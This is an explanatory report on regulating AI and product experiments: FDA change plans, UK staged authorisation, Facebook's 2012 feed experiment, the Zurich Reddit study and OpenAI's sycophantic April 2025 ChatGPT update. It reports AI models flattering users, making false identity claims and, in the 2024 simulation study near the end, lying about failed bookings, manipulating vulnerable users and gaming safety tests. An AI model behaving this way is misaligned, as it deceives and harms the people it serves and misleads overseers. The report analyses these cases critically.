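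In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds that it detects as many episodes as before, with as many false alarms, but can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise the monitor for prediction. This change is outside the plan, which contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission.

The second model needs review, even if it is more useful than the first and was trained just as carefully, because a warning about a future emergency requires different evidence. Staff would have to know how early the warning comes, how often the predicted emergency never happens, and whether treating a patient who is still stable does more good than harm. The retrained model also fails to reduce false alarms, so it would not have met the plan's original goal even if the maker had said nothing about prediction.

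### Which devices have plans

The FDA accepted a change plan before Congress wrote the practice into law. In February 2020, it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. By the end of 2024, the FDA had reported that most of the plans it had reviewed concerned machine learning, but it gave no total. It is unclear how many of the more than 1,000 AI devices it has authorised now have a change plan. If a device has one, its authorisation letter should include the plan's name and version number.

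It is also unclear whether the FDA has authorised a device that keeps learning without human intervention. MedTech Dive reported in late 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked, but the FDA may have authorised other kinds since. In the guidance's six examples, the maker collects the data or runs the tests itself before it releases a change, so the devices are still locked but can be updated faster.

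### The UK's proposal for learner plates

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in September 2025, wants medical AI to be authorised in stages. According to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a new model would start "under close supervision and tight guardrails" and receive fuller authorisation after real use had shown that it was safe and worked well.

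At the supervised stage, a device would go to selected healthcare providers. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a health technology news article, describes partnerships with providers that can demonstrate enough "AI readiness", with extra risk controls and evidence gathering to support full authorisation. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) describe readiness as having the infrastructure, governance and skills to use AI safely. At the March meeting, the commissioners discussed accrediting providers in tiers, but they agreed that "AI readiness" and a "novel" system still needed definitions. They also insisted that early access should not reduce a manufacturer's duty to show that its device is safe.

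A device would leave the supervised stage once there was evidence of its safety and performance in real patients. The stage's usefulness will depend largely on how much evidence the MHRA requires, because rare harms from a medical device take a long time to show up. To be 95% confident that a device seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, the selected hospitals would have to use it on about 30,000 patients with no cases of serious harm. If the MHRA accepts evidence from a few hundred patients, the stage will mostly catch common faults and problems with how the device fits into hospital work.

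The commission recommends continuous monitoring after full authorisation, for as long as a device is in use, and a searchable public source of information about its safety. The comparison with a learner driver is weaker here, because an update can replace the software that was tested. HTN reports that the commission also wants the MHRA to provide clear mechanisms for managing and authorising changes in advance. These could work much like the American plans, and the EU's AI Act has a related provision for pre-planned changes.

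An American change plan controls how a device may change once the FDA considers it safe and effective, while the British supervised stage would let patients use a device before all the evidence was in. The British stage openly combines deployment with testing, so patients would have a stronger reason to want to know which stage a device was at. The commission recommends telling patients when AI is part of their care, but that doesn't necessarily mean telling them that the device is still in the supervised stage.

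The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in a response published on October 6, 2026 (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (Bone, 2026) quotes the government's commitment to "developing" a more agile approach to regulating AI devices, so the MHRA still has to turn the recommendation into a working procedure.

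The MHRA has some experience with planned changes through AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials try out regulatory ideas before they become rules. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* describes one trial in which they applied the idea of designing updates in advance to a tool based on a large language model. On the day of the government's response, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of the programme, on monitoring devices after release.

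### Makers that check their own updates

Critics can object that a change plan puts the maker in charge of checking its own product. Under an American plan, the maker collects the data, retrains the model, runs the test, decides whether the new version has passed and, if it has, releases it. The FDA intends the maker to produce the same evidence it would have submitted without a plan, but this evidence stays in the maker's files. If the maker later applies for another change, it should summarize the updates it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

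The plan changes less than this description suggests. For an ordinary submission, too, makers run most of the tests and the FDA reads their results. Makers have also always decided which small changes need no submission. A plan removes some of their discretion, because they have to commit to a test and a pass mark before they see the results. Without that commitment, a company could test its new version on several measures and report only the one that improved.

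Patients lose the outside review between an update's test and its release. Suppose the maker of the intensive care monitor retrains it every week, but the retraining never reduces false alarms. Each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant reduction by luck. If the maker uses fresh test data each time, the chance that at least one version passes during a year is 1 − 0.975<sup>52</sup>, or about 73%. A reviewer would recognise a lucky pass from all 52 results, but would probably think the update worked if they saw only the released version's result.

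A good plan can prevent this by setting a stricter pass mark for repeated attempts, and the FDA asks makers to specify their statistical methods and record failures. But the FDA will see those records only if it asks for them or inspects the company. The chance of an inspection and the threat of seizure if the maker has ignored its plan are therefore important parts of the protection.

The FDA also considers whether the company has reliable procedures for designing and manufacturing its devices. For a device that needs premarket approval, the agency must reject a plan if those procedures don't meet its quality rules. In a 510(k) review, which most AI devices go through, the agency can generally refuse on these grounds only if the failure is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

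The objection is more serious for harms that the plan's tests don't measure. An update to the monitor could meet both conditions in the table while missing more emergencies among patients with one uncommon medical condition. The FDA asks makers how they will notice worse performance in subgroups, track diagnostic errors that don't count as reportable incidents, and return to an older version if necessary. These are the right questions, but a maker has little commercial reason to look hard for problems in a group that buys few of its devices.

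ABHI, the British trade association for health technology companies, has made a related complaint about devices that makers themselves classify as low-risk. In its response to an MHRA call for evidence, it described enforcement for these devices as "especially low-visibility" and warned that regulation doesn't create fair competition without credible enforcement. Regulated companies have a reason to want enforcement, since a careful maker pays for tests that a careless competitor can otherwise skip.

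The British proposal partly addresses this weakness because it involves people outside the company. Hospitals at the supervised stage would use the device on their own patients and could compare its results with what happened to those patients. In March, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked what performance data regulators can see under a change plan. According to HTN, its recommendations also include more regular performance reports and fines for makers that break the law. The FDA could reduce the same weakness without reviewing every version by requiring makers to submit all their test results, including failures, with each update.

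A hospital without the staff to carry out an independent check would have to rely on the maker's figures. Jennifer Dixon, a member of the commission and chief executive of the Health Foundation, a research charity, said in the commission's press release that "the real test" would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

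## Facebook's 2012 news feed experiment and the law on A/B tests

The maker of a medical device has to show somebody outside the company how it plans to change its product, but an internet company can usually run an A/B test on its users without telling anyone. Felten (2015) notes that much of the academic literature calls this a "randomized user test". Large companies run these tests constantly and don't need a permit.

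In January 2012 Facebook ran one such test to see whether it could change the emotions people expressed. When the results appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014, critics argued that Facebook had done psychological research on people without their consent. No authority seems to have decided whether the critics were right.

### What Facebook changed and measured

Facebook's News Feed is the list of friends' posts that users see when they open the site. Friends write more than anyone can read, so a ranking algorithm chooses what to show. In Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), a Facebook data scientist and two researchers then at Cornell University used the feed to test for emotional contagion, the spread of an emotion from one person to another. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English.

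Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Facebook left some positive posts out of one group's news feeds and some negative posts out of another's. Each post of the targeted kind had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the feed on other viewings.

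Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers needed two because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removes more of the feed than hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

They then counted the words that users themselves wrote that week.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in share of positive words | Change in share of negative words | Words written, compared with control group |
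|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | 99.7% |

The largest of these changes in emotional wording was a drop of one positive word per thousand. About 620,000 participants posted something, writing about 200 words each, so the difference comes to one fewer positive word for every five people over the week. The average user shown fewer positive posts would rank at about the 49th percentile of the control group instead of the 50th. Only a huge sample could reveal a difference this small. Kramer and his co-authors argued in their paper that small effects add up on a site of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

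The experiment is weaker evidence about how people felt. "I am not happy" contains a positive word, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the mood. But Facebook didn't know beforehand that the effect would be tiny, and an ethics board has to judge a plan by its foreseeable risks.

### Why Cornell did not review the experiment

Cornell had promised the federal government that it would apply the Common Rule to all its research on people. Jeffrey Hancock, a Cornell professor, and his graduate student Jamie Guillory would have needed an ethics board's approval to try to alter the moods of 700,000 people from a laboratory on campus.

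Cornell's board decided that this study did not need its review. Cornell explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never data about identifiable individuals, so he was "not directly engaged in human research" (Schroeder, 2016, *Why Can't We Be Friends?*). The federal research office's guidance uses much the same criterion. A university generally becomes engaged in a study when its staff intervene with the subjects, interact with them or obtain private information that identifies them.

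Johns Hopkins had benefited from a similar distinction in 2008, when it received only de-identified data about the infection checklist. But by then the Michigan hospitals were using the checklist to care for patients, whereas Facebook hid the posts to answer a research question. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research, which Kramer alone carried out.

James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland and the experiment's most persistent legal critic, calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering" in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015). A regulated institution outsources enough of the work to an unregulated one that neither has to seek participants' consent or review by an ethics board (IRB).

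The term suggests an intention to evade review, and there is little evidence of that. Cornell described its researchers' part as early discussions and analysis of results, and Facebook was already running many experiments of its own. But the loophole is real even if nobody meant to use it. Two scientists helped design an experiment on people, and their university's ethics board did not have to judge whether the design was acceptable.

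The journal had a policy of following the Common Rule too. In July 2014 its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. He did not retract the paper. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the rule, and the rule didn't prevent researchers from using Facebook's data.

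### Was it research, and did users consent?

The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, which had no federal funding for the study and had not volunteered to follow the rule. The rule's definitions still matter because Maryland has copied them into a law that covers private companies.

A study counts as research under the rule only if it aims at "generalizable knowledge", and Facebook said it had been testing its product. One of its privacy lawyers told Schroeder that the company wanted to check reports that using Facebook made people unhappy.

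The paper contains evidence for both descriptions. It presents the experiment as one of the tests Facebook uses to develop its ranking algorithm, in this case a test of "whether posts with emotional content are more engaging". It reports that people wrote less when their feeds were less emotional, which is useful to a company that wants them to write more. But most of the paper is about a question in psychology, whether emotions can spread between people who do not interact directly, and its conclusion is about people in general.

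In reply to Grimmelmann, Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argued that Facebook had set out to improve its service and only later shared some of what it learned. If that counts as research, the article continued, so does a blog's test of two headlines or a company's survey asking whether people prefer Coke or Pepsi.

These examples weaken Grimmelmann's case less than they seem to. A blogger who compares two headlines learns which one draws more readers to that article, and probably little else. The federal rules expressly exempt many taste tests. Some corporate experiments are much harder to classify. For example, a company might study how often people will tolerate notifications, then apply the findings to all its products. In the Michigan case, federal officials looked for hypotheses and aims in the researchers' own documents.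 By that method, the Facebook experiment was research, and many unpublished corporate experiments would be too.

Kramer and his co-authors wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". But the policy did not mention research at the time, as Kuhs (2016) points out in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing*. Facebook added the word "research" four months after the experiment, in a list of "internal operations". Even from the new wording, users would not have learned the experiment's purpose, its risks or how to refuse, all of which the Common Rule normally requires researchers to disclose.

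An ethics board might have waived consent. Michelle Meyer, a lawyer and bioethicist, argued soon after the story broke that a board could legitimately have approved the study. The risk was arguably minimal, and people who knew that Facebook was hiding their friends' cheerful posts would probably have written differently. Review would probably still have changed the experiment slightly, by adding a notice at the end. Facebook could easily have sent one, since it had a way to contact every participant. Schroeder also notes that the selection criteria did not exclude users under 18, for whom stricter rules apply.

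### Maryland's extension of the federal rule

Maryland passed its law after deaths and disputes in medical research. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after taking part in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. That autumn an assistant attorney general suggested that legislators look into covering research groups with no federal ties, according to Capital News Service's *Child Research Not Threatened by Court Ruling, Groups Assure Maryland Legislature* (2001).

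The legislature did so in House Bill 917, which took effect on October 1, 2002. The law extends the federal requirements to "all research using a human subject" (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*). In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that the bill closed the gap for research without federal funding but kept the federal exemptions for certain kinds of study. The bill also kept the federal definition of research (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001*). Product testing, which Schroeder describes as an exception to the law, is therefore exempt only when the test is not designed to produce generalizable knowledge.

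Grimmelmann argues from these provisions that Facebook broke Maryland law. In his view, Facebook conducted research, as federal law defines it, by intervening in the lives of identifiable people, some of them in Maryland. It had neither their informed consent nor an ethics board's approval. The premise that some participants were in Maryland is safe, because Facebook didn't select users by state. Even if only a third of the participants were American, about 4,000 of them would have lived in Maryland.

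Grimmelmann made the same case against the dating site OkCupid, which had told some badly matched users that they were good matches to see whether they would get along. Maryland law lets anyone request an ethics board's meeting minutes, so he asked both companies for theirs. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reports that Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply, and that he took this as an admission that they had no such boards.

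Facebook answered that neither the federal rule nor Maryland's law applied to research "conducted under these circumstances". It could have argued that legislators were thinking of hospitals, though the word "all" in Maryland's law counts against this. It could also have argued that a study run from California was not conducted in Maryland, which has some support because the Maryland Attorney General's summary refers to research "conducted in Maryland". Grimmelmann's reading is weakest on the definition of research, because a court that adopted his definition would have to say which other A/B tests were illegal.

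No court seems to have faced that task. In September 2014 Doug Gansler, Maryland's attorney general, said that his office would review the complaint and talk to the companies. He left office the following January, and it is unclear how the review ended. His powers were also poorly suited to the case. The text in Justia's *Maryland Health* lets the attorney general seek a court order "to prevent" unlawful research, but this experiment had ended more than two and a half years before Gansler's statement. The attorney general also cannot sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted.

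British and French data protection authorities also made inquiries, according to Schroeder. The main practical result came from Facebook itself, which in October 2014 announced a stricter internal review of its research. The company still decided which experiments needed review.

### Meyer's objection

*Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, an essay by Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris, defended companies that test their products in this way. It argued that companies, lawmakers and doctors "experiment" on people whenever they introduce something without knowing its effects. Facebook gave everyone a new way to share emotional news without first finding out how it would affect their moods. Few people objected to that, but many objected when Facebook compared two versions of the feed. Meyer calls this difference in reaction the A/B illusion. A company can escape criticism when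 it imposes A on everyone, but it is accused of treating users as guinea pigs when it gives A to half of them and B to the other half and learns which is better.

She and six colleagues tested the idea in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), a set of 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, which closely resembles the Michigan programme, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from catheters. In one version he prints a list of safety steps on the back of doctors' badges, and in another he hangs the list on the wall as a poster. In the third he randomly assigns patients to the badge or the poster for a year, then adopts whichever works better. Each participant read one version and rated how appropriate the decision was on a five-point scale. People rated the experiment lower than either the badge or the poster alone.

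The scenarios covered nine areas, including self-driving car design and poverty reduction. Not every scenario produced the effect, but it was about as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals. It also persisted when there was no reason to prefer A to B. Meyer and her colleagues found several partial explanations, such as the belief that experts should already know what works.

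Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached a different conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2020). In their studies, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the two policies being tested. Part of the disagreement is about how to count objections. If 20% of people object to A and a different 20% object to B, then 40% have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both, even if nobody minds experiments as such. A study in which each person judges only A, only B or only the experiment can't rule this out.

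Meyer's group therefore asked the same people to judge A, B and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, published in 2020, they found that people often disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies it compared. Other researchers then had trouble finding the effect elsewhere, as in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, a 2023 paper by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. The effect probably exists for some people and some scenarios, but is not a universal reaction to A/B tests.

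Even if everyone reacted this way, that would not settle what companies may do, because people who inconsistently accept an untested launch but reject a test could resolve the inconsistency by objecting to both. Meyer's argument also works best when a company might reasonably do either A or B to everyone. Facebook and OkCupid created their test versions only to see what would happen. Facebook was unlikely to launch a feed with fewer cheerful posts, and OkCupid was unlikely to tell all its badly matched users that they were compatible.

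### When the product trains on the results

The Facebook experiment produced a paper, and the company could decide what to do with the findings. If a product also learns in use, Meyer's objection supports some practices more than others.

A company that retrains its chatbot on last week's conversations and releases the result to everybody is making the kind of untested launch that Meyer warns about. Her argument supports giving the new version to a random portion of users first and comparing them with the rest. A rule that banned this comparison but allowed the untested launch would not protect users.

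The argument gives less support to continuous exploration. A two-week A/B test on 1% of ten million users exposes 100,000 people to an untried version and then stops. A system that learns by trial and error and tries an unproven response in 1% of ten million daily conversations does so 100,000 times a day for as long as it runs. It may also produce variants that no person has looked at, whereas Meyer compares A with B on the assumption that somebody considered both acceptable.

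If a company trains its product to get clicks and then compares versions by clicks, it will choose the version that gets the most clicks, whatever else that version does to people. Facebook's researchers at least measured something other than how much people used the site. Without experiments of that kind, it would be hard to know whether a product was making its users unhappy. But a company that finds such an effect can use that knowledge either to reduce the harm or to hold people's attention, and the case for running the test is the same either way.

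### The DETOUR Act

In April 2019 US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, proposed a bill to regulate experiments like Facebook's directly. The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act was mainly about designs that trick people into giving up their data. It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period.

The bill would have barred such a company from dividing users into groups for a behavioural or psychological experiment without each person's informed consent. The company would have had to set up an independent review board for this research and register the board with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It would also have had to tell users and the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

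The bill would have settled the argument about generalizable knowledge, because it covered behavioural research for any purpose. It would also have been open to Meyer's objection, since a company would have needed millions of individual agreements to compare two versions of a feed but none to give everyone the new one. The consent requirement might not have applied to a system that learns from all its users at once, without dividing them into groups. The review board would have been more useful for such a system, because its remit included research based on users' activity.

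Warner and Fischer reintroduced the bill in 2021, and it returned in 2023, but Congress never passed it. More recent proposals on chatbots address other issues. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would keep minors from using AI companions and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It is unclear whether any bill from 2025 or 2026 would specifically require consent or review for experiments by chatbot companies.

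### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

That leaves general consumer law, under which the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without deciding whether something is research or a test. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

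The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC about the Facebook experiment in July 2014, and Grimmelmann and a colleague also wrote to the agency. They had a plausible claim of deception, since Facebook had not told users it might experiment on them. Unfairness would have been harder to prove, because the FTC has said that emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and one fewer positive word per thousand is a very small injury. Schroeder wrote that the agency had taken no formal action by 2016.

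The FTC has a stronger case when a company breaks a written promise. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* describes a 2026 case in which the agency accused OkCupid of violating OkCupid's privacy policy by giving users' photos and location data to Clarifai, an AI company. The proposed settlement would forbid OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles data. A company can avoid this kind of case by writing a broader policy. If it says somewhere in its terms that it may test features and train on users' conversations, it has disclosed the practice, though few users will have read that disclosure.

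The FTC can also demand information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The documents could show how the companies experiment on users, but the FTC has not been reported to be seeking that information.

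### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used accounts that posed as people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments the accounts posted.

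For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the most promising. In one version of the experiment, the researchers first had a model infer the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In another, they used a model they had trained on forum comments that had changed people's minds. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity or a personal experience, such as being a trauma counsellor.

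The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed users on April 26. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers dropped their plan to publish, and the university formally warned the lead researcher.

Unlike Cornell's board, a Zurich ethics committee had considered the project beforehand. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. But the committee could only make recommendations, and the researchers went ahead without telling anyone on the forum. The university said afterwards that the committee would review such studies more strictly.

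A company could not safely copy the whole experiment. If its chatbot pretended to be a trauma counsellor, the FTC might well call that deceptive, and Reddit's rules would apply to the company's accounts too. The company could also study persuasion without deceiving anyone. OpenAI had already tested its models on posts from the same forum by showing their replies to human evaluators instead of posting them on Reddit.

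The parts of the Zurich study that don't depend on false identities are ordinary product development. A company can openly offer a chatbot, infer users' ages and politics from their conversations, and randomly vary how the chatbot argues with them. It can then train the next version on the replies that changed the most minds. In the United States, no ethics committee would have to review the plan, and the company could describe all of this in its terms of service as improving the product.

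## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' ratings and tried out on a small number of customers. It flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users and praise them whether or not they are right. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

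### From candidate models to full release

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Its parameters stayed fixed between versions, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones in a single candidate model, which goes through several checks before release.

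| Check | What OpenAI examines | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding and chat, and on personality | Generally good |
| Expert trials | How the model behaves in long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
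| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it had not made their work part of the release process. It had already stated in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic.

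OpenAI had good metrics, but a few testers were uneasy. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called that decision wrong.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

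### What employees said about HH

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside the company. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

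The details of the A/B test come from unnamed employees. Four of them said that the candidate known internally as HH won because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. But three people described the same specific step, which suggests the company had a more definite warning than its statement implies.

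The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. So the rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but the restored model was still too sycophantic.

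### How the ratings changed what training rewarded

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. The April update added a further reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI has not said whether it used a second model to turn the ratings into scores, as developers usually do in RLHF.

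The effect of adding a signal is easiest to see with numbers, which are purely illustrative here. Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. (Someone did ask ChatGPT about a "soggy cereal cafe" as a joke after the update, and it replied that the idea "has potential".) The model can give a candid answer, which explains why the café will probably fail, or a flattering one. The primary signal *P* gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. The signal from users' ratings, *U*, gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w*, the total reward is

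*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wU*.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.675 | Neither |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.69 | Flattering |

The preferred answer changes at a weight of 0.25, which is the candid answer's lead on *P* divided by the sum of the two leads: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6). The candid answer has the same lead on the primary signal in every row, but that lead counts for less as *w* grows. Adding a signal can therefore weaken the effect of an existing one that hasn't changed. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

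The word "together" matters because each change had looked beneficial by itself. The update also included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory. Suppose one of those changes narrowed the candid answer's lead on *P* from 0.2 to 0.1, with scores of 0.75 and 0.65. The candid answer would still win if ratings had no weight. It also wins in the table, where ratings have a weight of 0.2 but its lead on *P* is still 0.2. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would therefore approve both, but together they give the candid answer 0.66 and the flattering answer 0.70.

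OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that the company's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### Was this a test on people?

Users' earlier ratings helped to train HH, and the behaviour of users in the A/B test persuaded OpenAI to release it. The A/B test was therefore not an independent check, even with new users and new conversations, because people who like flattery would reward it in both the ratings and the test.

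Whether the update involved testing on people depends on the stage. A user who clicked a thumbs-up was using a finished product, and OpenAI kept the rating for later use. That is learning in use, but it did not expose the user to an untried model. In the A/B test, however, OpenAI gave some customers a model it had not decided to release in order to find out how they would react, which is testing by any ordinary definition. OpenAI itself lists the A/B test among the ways it reviews models "before deployment", although the people in it were asking ChatGPT for help with their own affairs, just like everyone else.

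OpenAI's account does not mention asking users whether they wanted to take part in the April test. The company says future releases may include an "alpha" phase for people who opt in, which suggests that the test had no such step. As with Facebook's news feed experiment, US law generally did not require consent or an outside review.

The full release was deployment, since OpenAI meant the model for ordinary use and believed it was good enough. It was also when the company discovered the fault. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to be wary. Someone who quit a job on the chatbot's advice that weekend would have needed to know that its answers had been skewed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, lists as an open question how OpenAI told users this after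 the rollback.

### What the A/B test could not detect

An A/B test can show that people prefer one version, but not that the version is better for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Brief conversations with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted the model more. An A/B test that measures ratings and return visits counts all of this in the model's favour.

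A/B tests can also miss increases in rare harms. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an A/B test gave each version to 100,000 people, and the new one raised that share by a fifth. The company would find about 84 people with such signs in the group using the new version and 70 in the other. That difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April, the same increase would mean 70,000 more people with such signs.

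In practice OpenAI would not have found the 84 people either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. A thumbs-up does not measure outcomes like these. The cases don't establish what effect HH had, because it was in general use for only a few days and the reporters describe troubling conversations before and after it.

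The other limit is time. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys compliments from ChatGPT on the first day may find them irritating by the tenth, or may have come to depend on them.

### Simulations from 2024

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described a more extreme version of this problem five months before the update. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. After each round of training, they collected conversations with the updated model and used the new ratings for the next round, much as a company could do after each release.

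In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to encourage them. The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well almost always in these scenarios, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

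Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy scenario so that only a minority of users rewarded harmful answers. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A company might welcome such a model because manipulating a few users can raise its overall approval rate. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the share of them who rate the model's answers well rises from 20% to 90% once it starts to manipulate them. If the share among all other users stays at 70%, the overall approval rate rises from 69.0% to 70.4%, which would look like a modest improvement in a large A/B test.

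The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

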